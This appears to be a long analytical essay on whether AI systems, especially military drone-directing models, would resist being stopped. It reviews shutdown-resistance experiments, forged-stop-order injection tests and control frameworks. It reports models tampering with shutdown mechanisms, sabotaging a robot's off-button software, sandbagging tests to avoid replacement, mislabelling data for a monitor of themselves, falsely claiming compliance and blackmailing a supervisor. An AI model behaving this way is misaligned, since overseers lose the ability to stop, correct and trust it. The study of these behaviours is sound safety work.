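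This was a single study, and it tested only one task, in which nothing could hurt anybody. When the researchers told the models to accept shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that explaining to models how to comply removed the resistance. Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

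This is a persuasive objection to forecasts of extinction, but the army in the running case has a problem even if only the middle step is true. If some systems, in some situations, resist unless somebody intervenes, that is enough to keep the drones over the village in the air. Models did resist when a shutdown would interrupt an unfinished task, and machines in battle are normally in that situation. The good behaviour of twelve models out of thirteen also does little to protect an army that has installed the thirteenth in every truck.

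### What a stop order tells the machine

Thorstad answers Thornley's theorems with a story about his dog. The dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to, because the command changes the dog's preferences. Thornley's agent compares being on with being off before anyone has asked it for anything. Thorstad adds an earlier stage at which a person can request a shutdown. The request is evidence that carrying on may do serious harm, and it also gives an agent that respects people's wishes a reason to care whether it interferes with the button, contrary to one of Thornley's conditions.

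Some invented numbers show how the first effect works. Suppose holding the bridge is worth 1 to the robot and shutting down is worth 0. The robot estimates a 1% chance that staying will cause some terrible harm, which it scores at −50. Carrying on is worth 0.99 − 0.5, or 0.49, so it stays. A stop order raises its estimate of the chance of harm to 10%. Carrying on is now worth 0.9 − 5, or −4.1, so the robot shuts down. It would still shut down even if it suspected that almost nine in ten stop orders were enemy forgeries that carried no information.

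But if the robot scores the same harm at −5, carrying on after the order is still worth 0.4, so it ignores the order. A request therefore stops only a machine that already gives the harm enough weight. Thorstad remarks that his dog often disobeys him but "will not eat me". He accepts that his opponents could deny that future systems will give harm enough weight, but he wants them to state and defend that assumption.

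A military robot is a harder case than the dog. Its makers have trained it to harm some people and spare others, and the officers may be calling it off because it has confused the two. If it is confident that the village is an enemy position, it will treat their order as weaker evidence of a mistake. The officers may also have no time to give reasons, and Thorstad himself expects systems to obey an urgent request backed by good reasons more readily than a bare announcement.

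### Models with more than one aim

Thorstad also examines a formal argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) about situations an agent never met in training. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have produced ideal behaviour in training. Suppose a new situation offers a choice between shutting down and nine activities the agent could repeat for ever. For each reward function that ranks shutdown highest, nine others, equally compatible with the training, swap shutdown with one of the activities. A patient agent would then choose shutdown in only about one case in ten.

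Thorstad considers the assumption implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats does not need a separate lesson about stealing an unattended albino snake. Modern models likewise learn what theft is and usually apply the idea to new cases. On this account, a trained model has many learned concerns, which can include respect for a stop order, and it need not pursue a single goal at every cost.

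That seems a better description of current models than a random draw from all possible goals. But it removes only one reason to expect resistance, and a model's behaviour still depends on what its training contained. Thorstad agrees that models should get ample experience of shutdown requests during training, in case they now get little. A model that learned mostly by winning simulated battles against opponents who jammed and forged its orders might just as readily generalise the habit of pressing on. Thornley's theorems also require orderly preferences, which an agent can have whether it has one goal or a hundred.

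Designing an AI not to resist shutdown has a downside, which Thorstad calls a safety tax. His example comes from Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. They learned to choose the length of a run almost at random and to do nearly as well as possible within it.

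How long a machine runs often matters, however. A scout drone might be able to photograph ten positions on one battery, or fifty if it flies back to recharge. If it were neutral about how long it ran, it would recharge half the time and average thirty, twenty fewer than if it always recharged. This loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. An army might accept the loss in order to have a weapon it can always stop, but the decision will be harder if its enemy has decided otherwise.

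### Institutions that move slowly

A machine inclined to resist shutdown can do little until somebody puts it in charge of something, and large organisations are slow to do that. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a more general argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, patients will still have to wait years for clinical trials. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to treating AI as something like "a separate species".

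Kapoor and colleagues therefore want many defences besides well-behaved models, and they call resilience the most neglected. They write about society as a whole, but for an army, resilience would mean being able to hold the valley, perhaps badly, with the directing model switched off.

Military evidence supports the claim that AI adoption is slow. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation that the Pentagon has called for. Each delay gives someone another chance to notice that a system does not stop when told. But Steckler lists the bottlenecks to help the Pentagon clear them, and clearing each one removes some of the delay that this argument relies on.

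War also changes how institutions adapt. A commentary in War on the Rocks criticises a 30-day deployment mandate that compresses the testing of new models. Kapoor and colleagues say that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. Slowness protects an army only while it is still deciding what to connect to the model, because a slow institution will also be slow to take back control of its drones once the model commands them.

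### Pressure to hand over control

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) expects armies to connect their systems extensively. He argues that soldiers protect existing forces because people in the chain of command can question an order that does not fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. Perfectly loyal machines would do none of these things. As they replace people, control becomes concentrated in a few nodes, and a hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned system could gain control of much of the force by taking over one of them.

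Torges expects this to come about as a by-product of armed forces seeking more capability at lower cost, without any general having to want it. In the running case, the army now uses three trucks for work that would require 225 pilots at one per vehicle in eight-hour shifts. Autonomous systems also do not tire or freeze under fire. Many of the decisions to adopt them would look sensible on their own, and the officer who approved the third truck might never have seen the plan for the first two.

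Torges writes that once a rival automates, matching it can become a "forced move". The pressure to match is greatest on commanders who worry least about losing control. Suppose that fighting an automated army with slower, human decisions is worth 0, and that fighting it with an automated army of one's own is worth 1. Matching the rival is then the better choice as long as the expected harm from losing control is below 1. A commander who considers that harm negligible will feel forced to match, while one who expects to lose the army will not.

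Funding is moving in the same direction. Breaking Defense (2026) reported an American funding request of almost $55 billion for autonomous warfare, and observed that enthusiasts and sceptics agree that humans must stay in control but are much less clear about how. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, points out that armies need autonomy most where communications fail and decisions have to be fast. In those same conditions, current models are most dangerously fragile, operators are most inclined to trust them, and no human is in a position to step in.

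### Orders that arrive and change little

Control can also weaken even when every order gets through. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways this can happen with AI agents and traces each to an ability that older military machines lacked. A drone that flies between fixed points, for example, cannot misread an instruction because it does not interpret instructions. The examples on the right apply the paper's categories to the river valley.

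| Failure | Ability behind it | In the river valley |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | Following orders in ordinary language | "Watch the valley" comes to include a village that overlooks it |
| Correction absorption | Replanning | Told to leave the village, the model withdraws two drones and keeps six there |
| Belief resistance | Building its own picture of the world | It goes on treating the village as hostile after an officer has ruled that out |
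| Commitment irreversibility | Acting through chains of tools | Forty small, authorised moves leave the south bank without cover |
| State divergence | Working alone for long periods | The officers correct a plan that the model dropped six hours ago |
| Cascade severance | Coordinating with other agents | One faulty lead node makes the other two defensive, and all three become harder to correct |

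Sahoo works through an invented mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of them accept it. The commander tells all eight to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the instruction but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. Its correction impact ratio, which is the change in behaviour divided by the change the commander intended, is therefore 0.4.

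As a remedy, Sahoo proposes measuring control continuously with a score equal to the lowest of six measures, one for each failure. In the example, the score falls from 0.92 at the start to 0.64 when the false data arrives, then to 0.58 after the half-obeyed correction, which limits all the drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets the beliefs about the target held by the drone that only partly obeyed and rebuilds them from trusted sources. By minute 45 the score is back at 0.86. Sahoo chose these figures to show how the score behaves, so they are not evidence that it would work in the field. The half-obeyed correction is the useful part of the example because it could happen whenever a planner has collected a lot of evidence for a mistaken belief, even without a wish to survive or a hidden aim.

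Human staff officers also absorb corrections, and armies have sometimes welcomed it. Torges counts a subordinate who stalls on a reckless order as a safeguard, but a machine that did the same would fail Sahoo's test. An army that wants both this safeguard and a machine that passes the test would have to specify which orders the machine may resist. Orders to stop are the easiest to exclude, since refusing to stop protects nobody from a reckless commander.

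### A working switch that nobody presses

The officers in the running case decided to halt everything on the fourth day, but they might easily have waited. Suppose halting means giving up the valley, a loss of 30 on some scale, while leaving a real malfunction running would mean a loss of 100. If halting prevents the second loss entirely, the officers should halt once they think the chance of a malfunction is above 30%. If they put the chance at 10%, they will keep watching, which is the right choice on those numbers.

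Automation raises how sure officers must be that something is wrong before they halt the machine. At first the army can send its own pilots to cover the valley, so a halt does little harm. After a year it has reassigned the pilots, and a halt would expose the troops on the near bank, a loss of 60. The officers now need to be 60% sure that something is wrong, although the machine is no more reliable than before. Frank Kendall, when he was US Air Force secretary, allowed for humans supervising AI in combat but warned that "if you try to intervene you are going to lose". A commander who believes that would use the switch only in peacetime.

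Their estimate of the chance is also likely to be too low. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, say that it replaces judgement with deference. They argue that commanders develop intuition through practice, so a staff that defers for long enough will lose the skill it would need to overrule the machine. The War on the Rocks commentary attributes part of the deference to style, because fluent recommendations with exact coordinates make a model seem knowledgeable. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe the change over five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, people interpret and check the software's output. By the fourth, they defer to it because it seems reliable, and at the fifth they exercise their judgement in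 designing the system rather than at the moment of action.

A clever system is also harder to judge, because its good plans may look like faults. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) ask whether a commander would risk thousands of lives on a strategy that experience suggests will fail, and discuss Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863. If the model can sometimes find good plans that its officers would miss, drones over an unexpected village might be a mistake or might be the reason the army is winning.

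People do sometimes doubt machines. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more. But he could act on his doubt by not passing on an alarm, whereas an officer who doubts a model in the middle of a battle has to order a shutdown that may lose the battle. Deference also varies. According to the same War on the Rocks commentary, operators who distrust a system work around it, so an army could end up with some units that never use the model even though others follow it without question.

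### Maven and the school at Minab

The largest recent test of deference came in the war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a software platform for intelligence and command. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

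On that first day, 28 February 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) gives a figure of 123 schoolchildren killed.

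The error began years earlier. The site had once been listed as a military facility, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. US officials gave these details, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of American press coverage. They also said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If both statements are accurate, those staff were relying on a check that the company did not consider its job.

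Much of this is disputed. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target, and also reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. The IBTimes UK headline says the Pentagon blamed the AI, but the article describes an unreleased review that listed reliance on Maven alongside old intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. In July, The Jerusalem Post relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and as of late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

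Nobody has reported that the software disobeyed an order, so Minab is not evidence of shutdown resistance. Petraeus's account would not rule out the AI's involvement, because the critics of commanders worry about people who approve what a machine recommends. Still, an outdated record could have led human planners to the same building without any software.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, too fast for a single officer to think about each one. But if a fresh check of each target took an analyst an hour, 42 analysts on duty at all times could have covered them all, and the American military could have found that many. On these figures, the limit was how many people it had assigned to checking, and the review reportedly found that it had been cutting such staff. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended and that the humans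 may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### The case for building it anyway

Some military thinkers accept most of this diagnosis but draw the opposite conclusion. Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, want the United States to lead in "empowered military AI", systems that make lethal decisions on their own. They call such systems scary, but argue that "we should not do it" differs from "we cannot do it", and point out that moral objections have rarely stopped anyone from building a weapon.

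Hill and Gerras give three reasons for expecting these systems to arrive. First, human decisions are limited because people tire, forget and get emotional, and they see no comparable limit for machines. Second, keeping a human in the loop will fail, because fast and complex operations will overwhelm the people who have to approve each step, and those people will take shortcuts that undermine the system. Hill and Gerras quote Kendall's warning to support this point. Third, they expect Russia and China to go ahead whatever America does. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations and fear an American lead. Authoritarian governments also fear their own soldiers, who, unlike machines, might mutiny.

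The worst future Hill and Gerras describe is one in which systems with no safety controls have spread widely, and they call for a new generation of arms control experts to work with allies and adversaries. But they argue that "there is no seat at the arms control table without arms". They would also require the systems to beat the best human experts in demanding simulations before the military adopted them. If decades of honest effort failed to produce such a system, they would have the military give up the attempt.

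Their third reason is the most convincing, and the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia fits it. The argument about coups is less convincing, because a ruler who replaces unreliable officers with obedient machines creates the concentrated control that Torges warns a coup plotter could exploit.

The proposed test also has a gap, because a system could pass it by beating every human expert in simulation without ever receiving an order to stop. If stopping mid-battle loses the battle, a test that rewards only victory will even favour systems that are slow to comply. Testers could send stop orders at bad moments and score the response, which would cost far less than the weapons. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, also expects AI to make war faster than human thought, and concludes that officers will need a better education in AI and in stating their intent. That education would help them before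 a battle starts, but would not give them more time to decide whether to halt it.

### Where the views divide

The disagreement over motive matters less to an army than to a philosopher, because a system with no motive to resist can still do great damage if nobody stops it. The two views also differ on whether the machine's need for electricity offers any protection. Those who trust the switch can point out, as Potapov did, that machines still depend on human industry. But if commanders are the weak point, that dependence protects nobody, because an army that thinks it needs the machine will keep fuelling and repairing it.

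| Question | The system would resist and could win | The switch would work | Commanders would give control away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a motive to resist? | Yes, almost any goal supplies one | Perhaps in some situations; nobody has shown it for catastrophic ones | It needs none, because an obedient system can do the damage |
| Who keeps it in electricity? | The system, with hardware it rents and people it pays, persuades or threatens | People, who can stop supplying it | The army, which wants it running |
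| How does it gain other machines? | Copies join in and acquire more hardware | Slowly, because institutions control each new connection | The army connects them, to save money and keep up with its enemy |
| Do the operators have the will to stop it? | Yes, though perhaps too late | Yes, and slow adoption gives them time | Often not in mid-battle, and less as they come to depend on it |
| Do they have the means? | Not against a better planner or enough copies | Yes | Yes at first, but fewer people remain who could take over |

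## Whether AI systems resist being stopped: the experiments

Researchers can test part of the dispute over motive directly. They give a model a job, order it to stop or warn it of a coming shutdown, and record what it does. In more than 160,000 such runs, none involving a weapon, most models stopped most of the time. But some often carried on, and small changes in wording changed the results a great deal.

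### Maths problems and a coming shutdown

The largest of these experiments is the maths test that Thorstad criticised. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Partway through, the model received a message saying that the command for fetching the next problem would now shut the machine down. A model that accepted this ran the command and was shut down before finishing, while one that resisted interfered with the shutdown mechanism to continue with the remaining problems.

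According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs when they had no instructions about it. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

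A model usually receives a system prompt, which contains standing rules from whoever deploys it, and then the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that models consistently obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt. In the worst case, a model interfered in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. An army would probably put a permanent rule about stop orders in the system prompt, where these models were more likely to disobey it.

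Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* rebuilt the experiment with a stricter measure, which counted anything except fetching the next problem at once as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed in only 7% of 1,000 runs without an instruction about shutdown and in 84% with one. It passed every time when the message put shutdown first and explained that complying meant running the command, even when the message added that a newer model would replace it. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini. A one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, reproduced the pattern on o4-mini, which resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with the original wording and in none of 100 with DeepMind's.

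A model with a perfect score over 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. If each of the seventy-five vehicles in the running case had its own model with that failure rate, and the failures were independent, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one would ignore a stop order.

### A robot dog and a red button

Palisade Research, the group behind the maths experiment, then tested a language model controlling a robot. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, the model had to patrol a room with a robot dog, using the dog's camera to see and sending it movement commands. A big red button in the room was labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would turn the dog off at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by altering the software that handled it. This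 happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this resistance rarer in simulation but did not eliminate it.

Ten trials are too few to estimate precisely how often a robot would resist. A result of 3 in 10 is consistent with any true rate from about 7% to 65%, so it is not good evidence that the real dog resisted less than the simulated one. But the model did connect a hand on a button with its own shutdown and act to prevent it, and one clear case is enough to show that this behaviour can occur outside a text-only test.

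The demonstration also depended on how the dog was built, because its button sent a request to software that the model could change. A switch that cut the battery would have involved no software for the model to alter.

### Signed stop orders

In the maths experiment, the warning was a line of text that the model could not check. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, gave models a way to check. They took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off at some point and inserted a stop order. The model under test received the recording as its own history and had to respond. It could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for the order's cryptographic signature to be checked against the operator's key. A model that stopped without asking for this check still counted as compliant.

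Some of the recordings showed agents repairing real software (from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark) or working at a computer's command line (from Terminal-Bench 2). Others were real sessions between developers and AI assistants, from the SWE-chat collection. The experiment tested seven models on fifty tasks from each of the three sources, with six wordings of the order and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests.

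Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. The same model failed in only 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench, so an army that tested it only on software repairs would have underestimated its failure rate at the command line by a factor of thirteen. Wording also mattered. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of orders that began "Stop now, please", while all seven models together failed to comply with only 0.3% of notices that the team had cancelled the task.

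Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the order. These cases made up 61% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. In almost a fifth of the SWE-chat failures, the model accepted the order and asked for no delay but chose the option to postpone, which looks like a mistake with the controls rather than defiance. Leaving these cases out would lower the SWE-chat failure rate from 1.4% to about 1.1%.

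Models seldom announced that they would continue. Only 17% of failures on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench were registered postponements or refusals. In most of the others, the model issued the next command of the task. Officers would therefore have to watch what a machine did after the order, because they would miss most of these cases if they expected it to object.

Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never sending a stop order would score as fully compliant. Their software blocked every task command a model proposed, so a model that agreed to stop might not have stayed stopped. All the goals came from the task, so the results do not show how a model would behave if it had picked up a harmful goal in training.

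### Forged stop orders

Biyani and colleagues had earlier sent the same six orders as plain text, without a signature or any way to check one. They also planted false stop orders, 32 times per model, in files and database results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. A model should not obey orders found in such data, so a model that stopped in these runs had failed.

| Model | Ignored signed orders | Ignored unsigned orders | Obeyed planted orders |
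|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In the Terminal-Bench tests without signatures, the models that most reliably obeyed genuine orders were also the easiest to stop with planted, false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of genuine orders but stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Qwen never stopped for a planted order but ignored almost half of the genuine ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was nearly as hard to fool and ignored 23% of genuine orders. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to both obeying genuine orders and ignoring planted ones.

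An army faces the same trade-off when it decides how strictly its radios should check a stop order. A model that directs drones is more exposed than a radio because it has to read material from the enemy, such as intercepted messages and captured documents. If the model obeys any stop request, the enemy can halt the drones by planting one in that material.

Suppose that in one month the officers send one genuine order to halt and the enemy sends twenty false ones. At the rates in the table, a model like Gemini would halt wrongly about sixteen times and would have a 4% chance of ignoring the genuine order. A model like Qwen would never halt wrongly but would have a 47.5% chance of ignoring the genuine order. The army should prefer the first model only if it thinks one ignored order does more harm than about 37 false halts, and in the middle of a battle it might well not think so.

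These rates are rough. The planted orders all used one wording, an emergency halt from a "human overseer", which models obeyed most readily when it was genuine, so other forgeries might work less often. The signature check may also have helped less than the table suggests, because every signed order described itself as a signed directive from the operator, and that label alone may have persuaded some models. A check also helps only if the model uses it. On Terminal-Bench, models that dismissed a signed order as suspicious had seldom requested the check that would have confirmed it.

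### Confusion, unfinished work and doubt

*Model Incrimination* (2026) makes the general point that a worrying action does not prove that a model is misaligned, because confusion can produce the same action. The difference matters to an army because the remedies differ. Clearer wording should fix confusion, and a signature check should resolve doubt about who sent an order, but neither would help much against a model with a goal of staying in operation.

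Confusion explains much of the highest rates. Google DeepMind's team read Gemini's written reasoning from the runs where it was warned and still failed to comply. In every one, the model was trying to finish the maths task or at least keep its answers. The team concluded that the test showed a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions and was too noisy to measure any wish for self-preservation.

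In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya gave models an arithmetic exam and a document saying that any model scoring above 50% would be retrained instead of deployed. DeepSeek's R1 could answer nearly every question but scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looked like an attempt to avoid retraining. However, R1 often quoted a sentence about wanting to find out whether it could be deployed, and inferred that the testers were asking for a low score. When Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and made the consequences less prominent, the rate of low scores fell to between 4 and 7% for R1, and from about 32% to zero for o3. The changes also made the threat of retraining easier to overlook, so they may have weakened a motive to avoid it as well as reducing the misunderstanding.

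Confusion is a less convincing explanation of the failures in ShutdownMod, since "Stop now, please" is hard to misread. But Kimi K3 treated a message that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Unfinished work seems to have mattered more than confusion. On SWE-bench, models wrote that they were nearly done in 14% of failures and that the task came first in 12%, but gave no reason in more than half. The failure rate there also rose from 0.3% near the start of a task to 1.2% near the end. A drone that has almost reached its target would also be near the end of its task.

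The most common reason for failure on Terminal-Bench was doubt about the order, which models called suspicious in 39% of failures. Most of those failures came from Qwen. Qwen's overall failure rate fell from 21.6% for the earliest interruptions to 2.9% for the latest, largely because it called the order suspicious less often.

The theorists of the second section might reply that unfinished work is exactly the motive they predicted. One critic argued in the comments below DeepMind's post that a model that sees shutdown as an obstacle to its task is already reasoning as the theory predicts, and that clear instructions only outweigh that reasoning for now. Another commenter answered that explaining the maths test requires only a narrow version of the theory, in which the model resists because this shutdown would prevent this task, and that the test is no evidence that training has given models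 a general tendency to stay on. The narrow version is enough to explain the results, and the two versions would lead to different behaviour between missions. Once the relief column had crossed the bridge, a robot with the general motive might still resist being switched off, while one with the narrow motive would allow it. All three of DeepMind's models allowed shutdown when the order came after the maths was finished.

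### Evidence for a survival goal

The best evidence that AI agents resist being stopped for reasons beyond unfinished work comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*. They wrote 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or pass its work to a replacement. The agent learns from its own tools how the decision would affect it. Across fifteen models and 6,944 runs, agents showed what the study calls self-preservation in 26.4% of cases, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The term covers any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. Protesting and then complying also counts. In 70% of the self-preservation cases, though, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

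Gemini 3.1 Pro had ignored only 1.1% of signed stop orders on Terminal-Bench. The broad definition explains little of the difference, since the model blocked the outcome in nearly nine in ten of its SurvAIval cases. In ShutdownMod somebody orders the model to stop, while in most of SurvAIval's core scenarios the simulated person has fallen silent, and the model has to decide for itself and then carry out its own removal. A low failure rate on direct orders is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will do when its operators leave the decision to it.

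Zhang and colleagues then varied whether the result of a task would affect the agent itself. One agent had to label transcripts that would be used to train a lie detector. It mislabelled deceptive ones in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. Another agent took a short knowledge test and deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when the score had no consequences. In a separate comparison, changing the threat from permanent deletion to a restricted mode reduced the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the outcome from 24% to 12%.

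These results are harder to explain by confusion or unfinished work, because the task stayed the same and only the consequences changed. In the knowledge test, an agent might read the stated consequence as a hint about the score its testers want, a weakness Gerson and Aditya also found in their arithmetic exam. The lie detector is better evidence, because it is hard to see why anyone would want the labels wrong only when the detector monitored that agent.

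Other scenarios suggest that some of what the study counts as self-preservation is an attempt to protect people or work. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and erase its memory resisted in 10% of runs, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Resistance was at least as common when a budget cut threatened an ordinary software tool as when it threatened the agent. A machine that kept its drones flying to protect its own side's troops would have a similar motive, and its officers would find it just as hard to stop as one protecting itself.

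Agents resisted giving up access or computing power in 69% of runs. They resisted shutdown less often, at a rate near the middle of the range. An order to hand twenty drones to another unit is more like a request to give up access or computing power than a request to shut down. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, agents promised to comply but never did, and in another 9% they falsely claimed to have complied. Officers who relied on the model's own summaries would have trouble detecting this.

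A larger study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives less support to the idea that AI systems have a survival goal. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. They looked at actions such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI, and varied twelve features of each scenario independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they changed what a goal-directed agent would gain by misbehaving, and six were not. The two groups explained roughly equal shares of the changes in behaviour. The four features with the largest effects included a conflict of goals between the AI and its operators and explicit instructions not to misbehave, but not a threat to the AI, which was one of the strategic features. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* says that the even split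 is somewhat arbitrary, because a different set of features might have produced a different split.

These studies suggest that self-preservation for its own sake influences some models in some situations, but usually less than the task or the instructions do.

### Role-play and the suspicion of a test

A language model may also resist being stopped because the scenario resembles the many stories in its training text in which a machine resists. Zhang and colleagues suspect something like this in Qwen, whose written reasoning kept returning to its assigned goal and to plans for hiding its actions. They think this may reflect how it interpreted its role. A model controlling drones does the same damage whether it is playing a role or means to rebel, but if it is playing a role, a less dramatic prompt might be enough to fix the problem.

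Models also often recognise that they are in a test, which can distort the results in either direction. In DeepMind's version of the maths experiment, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. Where it had been warned about shutdown, the figure was 89%. If Gemini treated avoiding shutdown as the real challenge, the test exaggerated its resistance. The effect went the other way in a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4 had the opportunity to blackmail a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

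The models' suspicion that they were being tested does not seem to explain most of SurvAIval's results. Two of the three models whose reasoning Zhang and colleagues could read called almost every run a test and resisted anyway. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of resistance only from 68% to 60%.

ShutdownMod's SWE-chat sessions, which are recordings of real developers, partly avoid the problem. Two other AI models read the transcripts and estimated how likely each was to be a test. Once the stop order was in place, they gave the benchmark tasks scores of about 0.95 or higher and the SWE-chat sessions an average of 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave records of genuine use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the better guide to ordinary behaviour, at least in software work. However, the models under test may have recognised the recordings as tests more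 easily than the judging models did.

### Reports on the newest models

Models from late 2026 behave differently, even when they come from the same company. In SurvAIval, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates of self-preservation, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest, at 61%. In 43% of Haiku's cases, it handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, but many officers would welcome a machine that checked with them.

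Outside evaluators have mostly not found newer models to be more dangerous. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the lab's tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. In July 2026 the lab found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol carried a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. But such findings are becoming harder to interpret. Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before, and in February Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo has also found that the reinforcement learning used to train commercial models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe a grader will reward. A fall in visible misbehaviour could therefore mean that models are behaving better or only that they are getting better at passing tests.

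OpenAI describes a related problem that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons at length about what a test is for and what it rewards. By the end of one stage of training, this reasoning was so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally considered how its actions might change later versions of itself. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research. The model reasoned, for example, that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the scenarios did not mention training.

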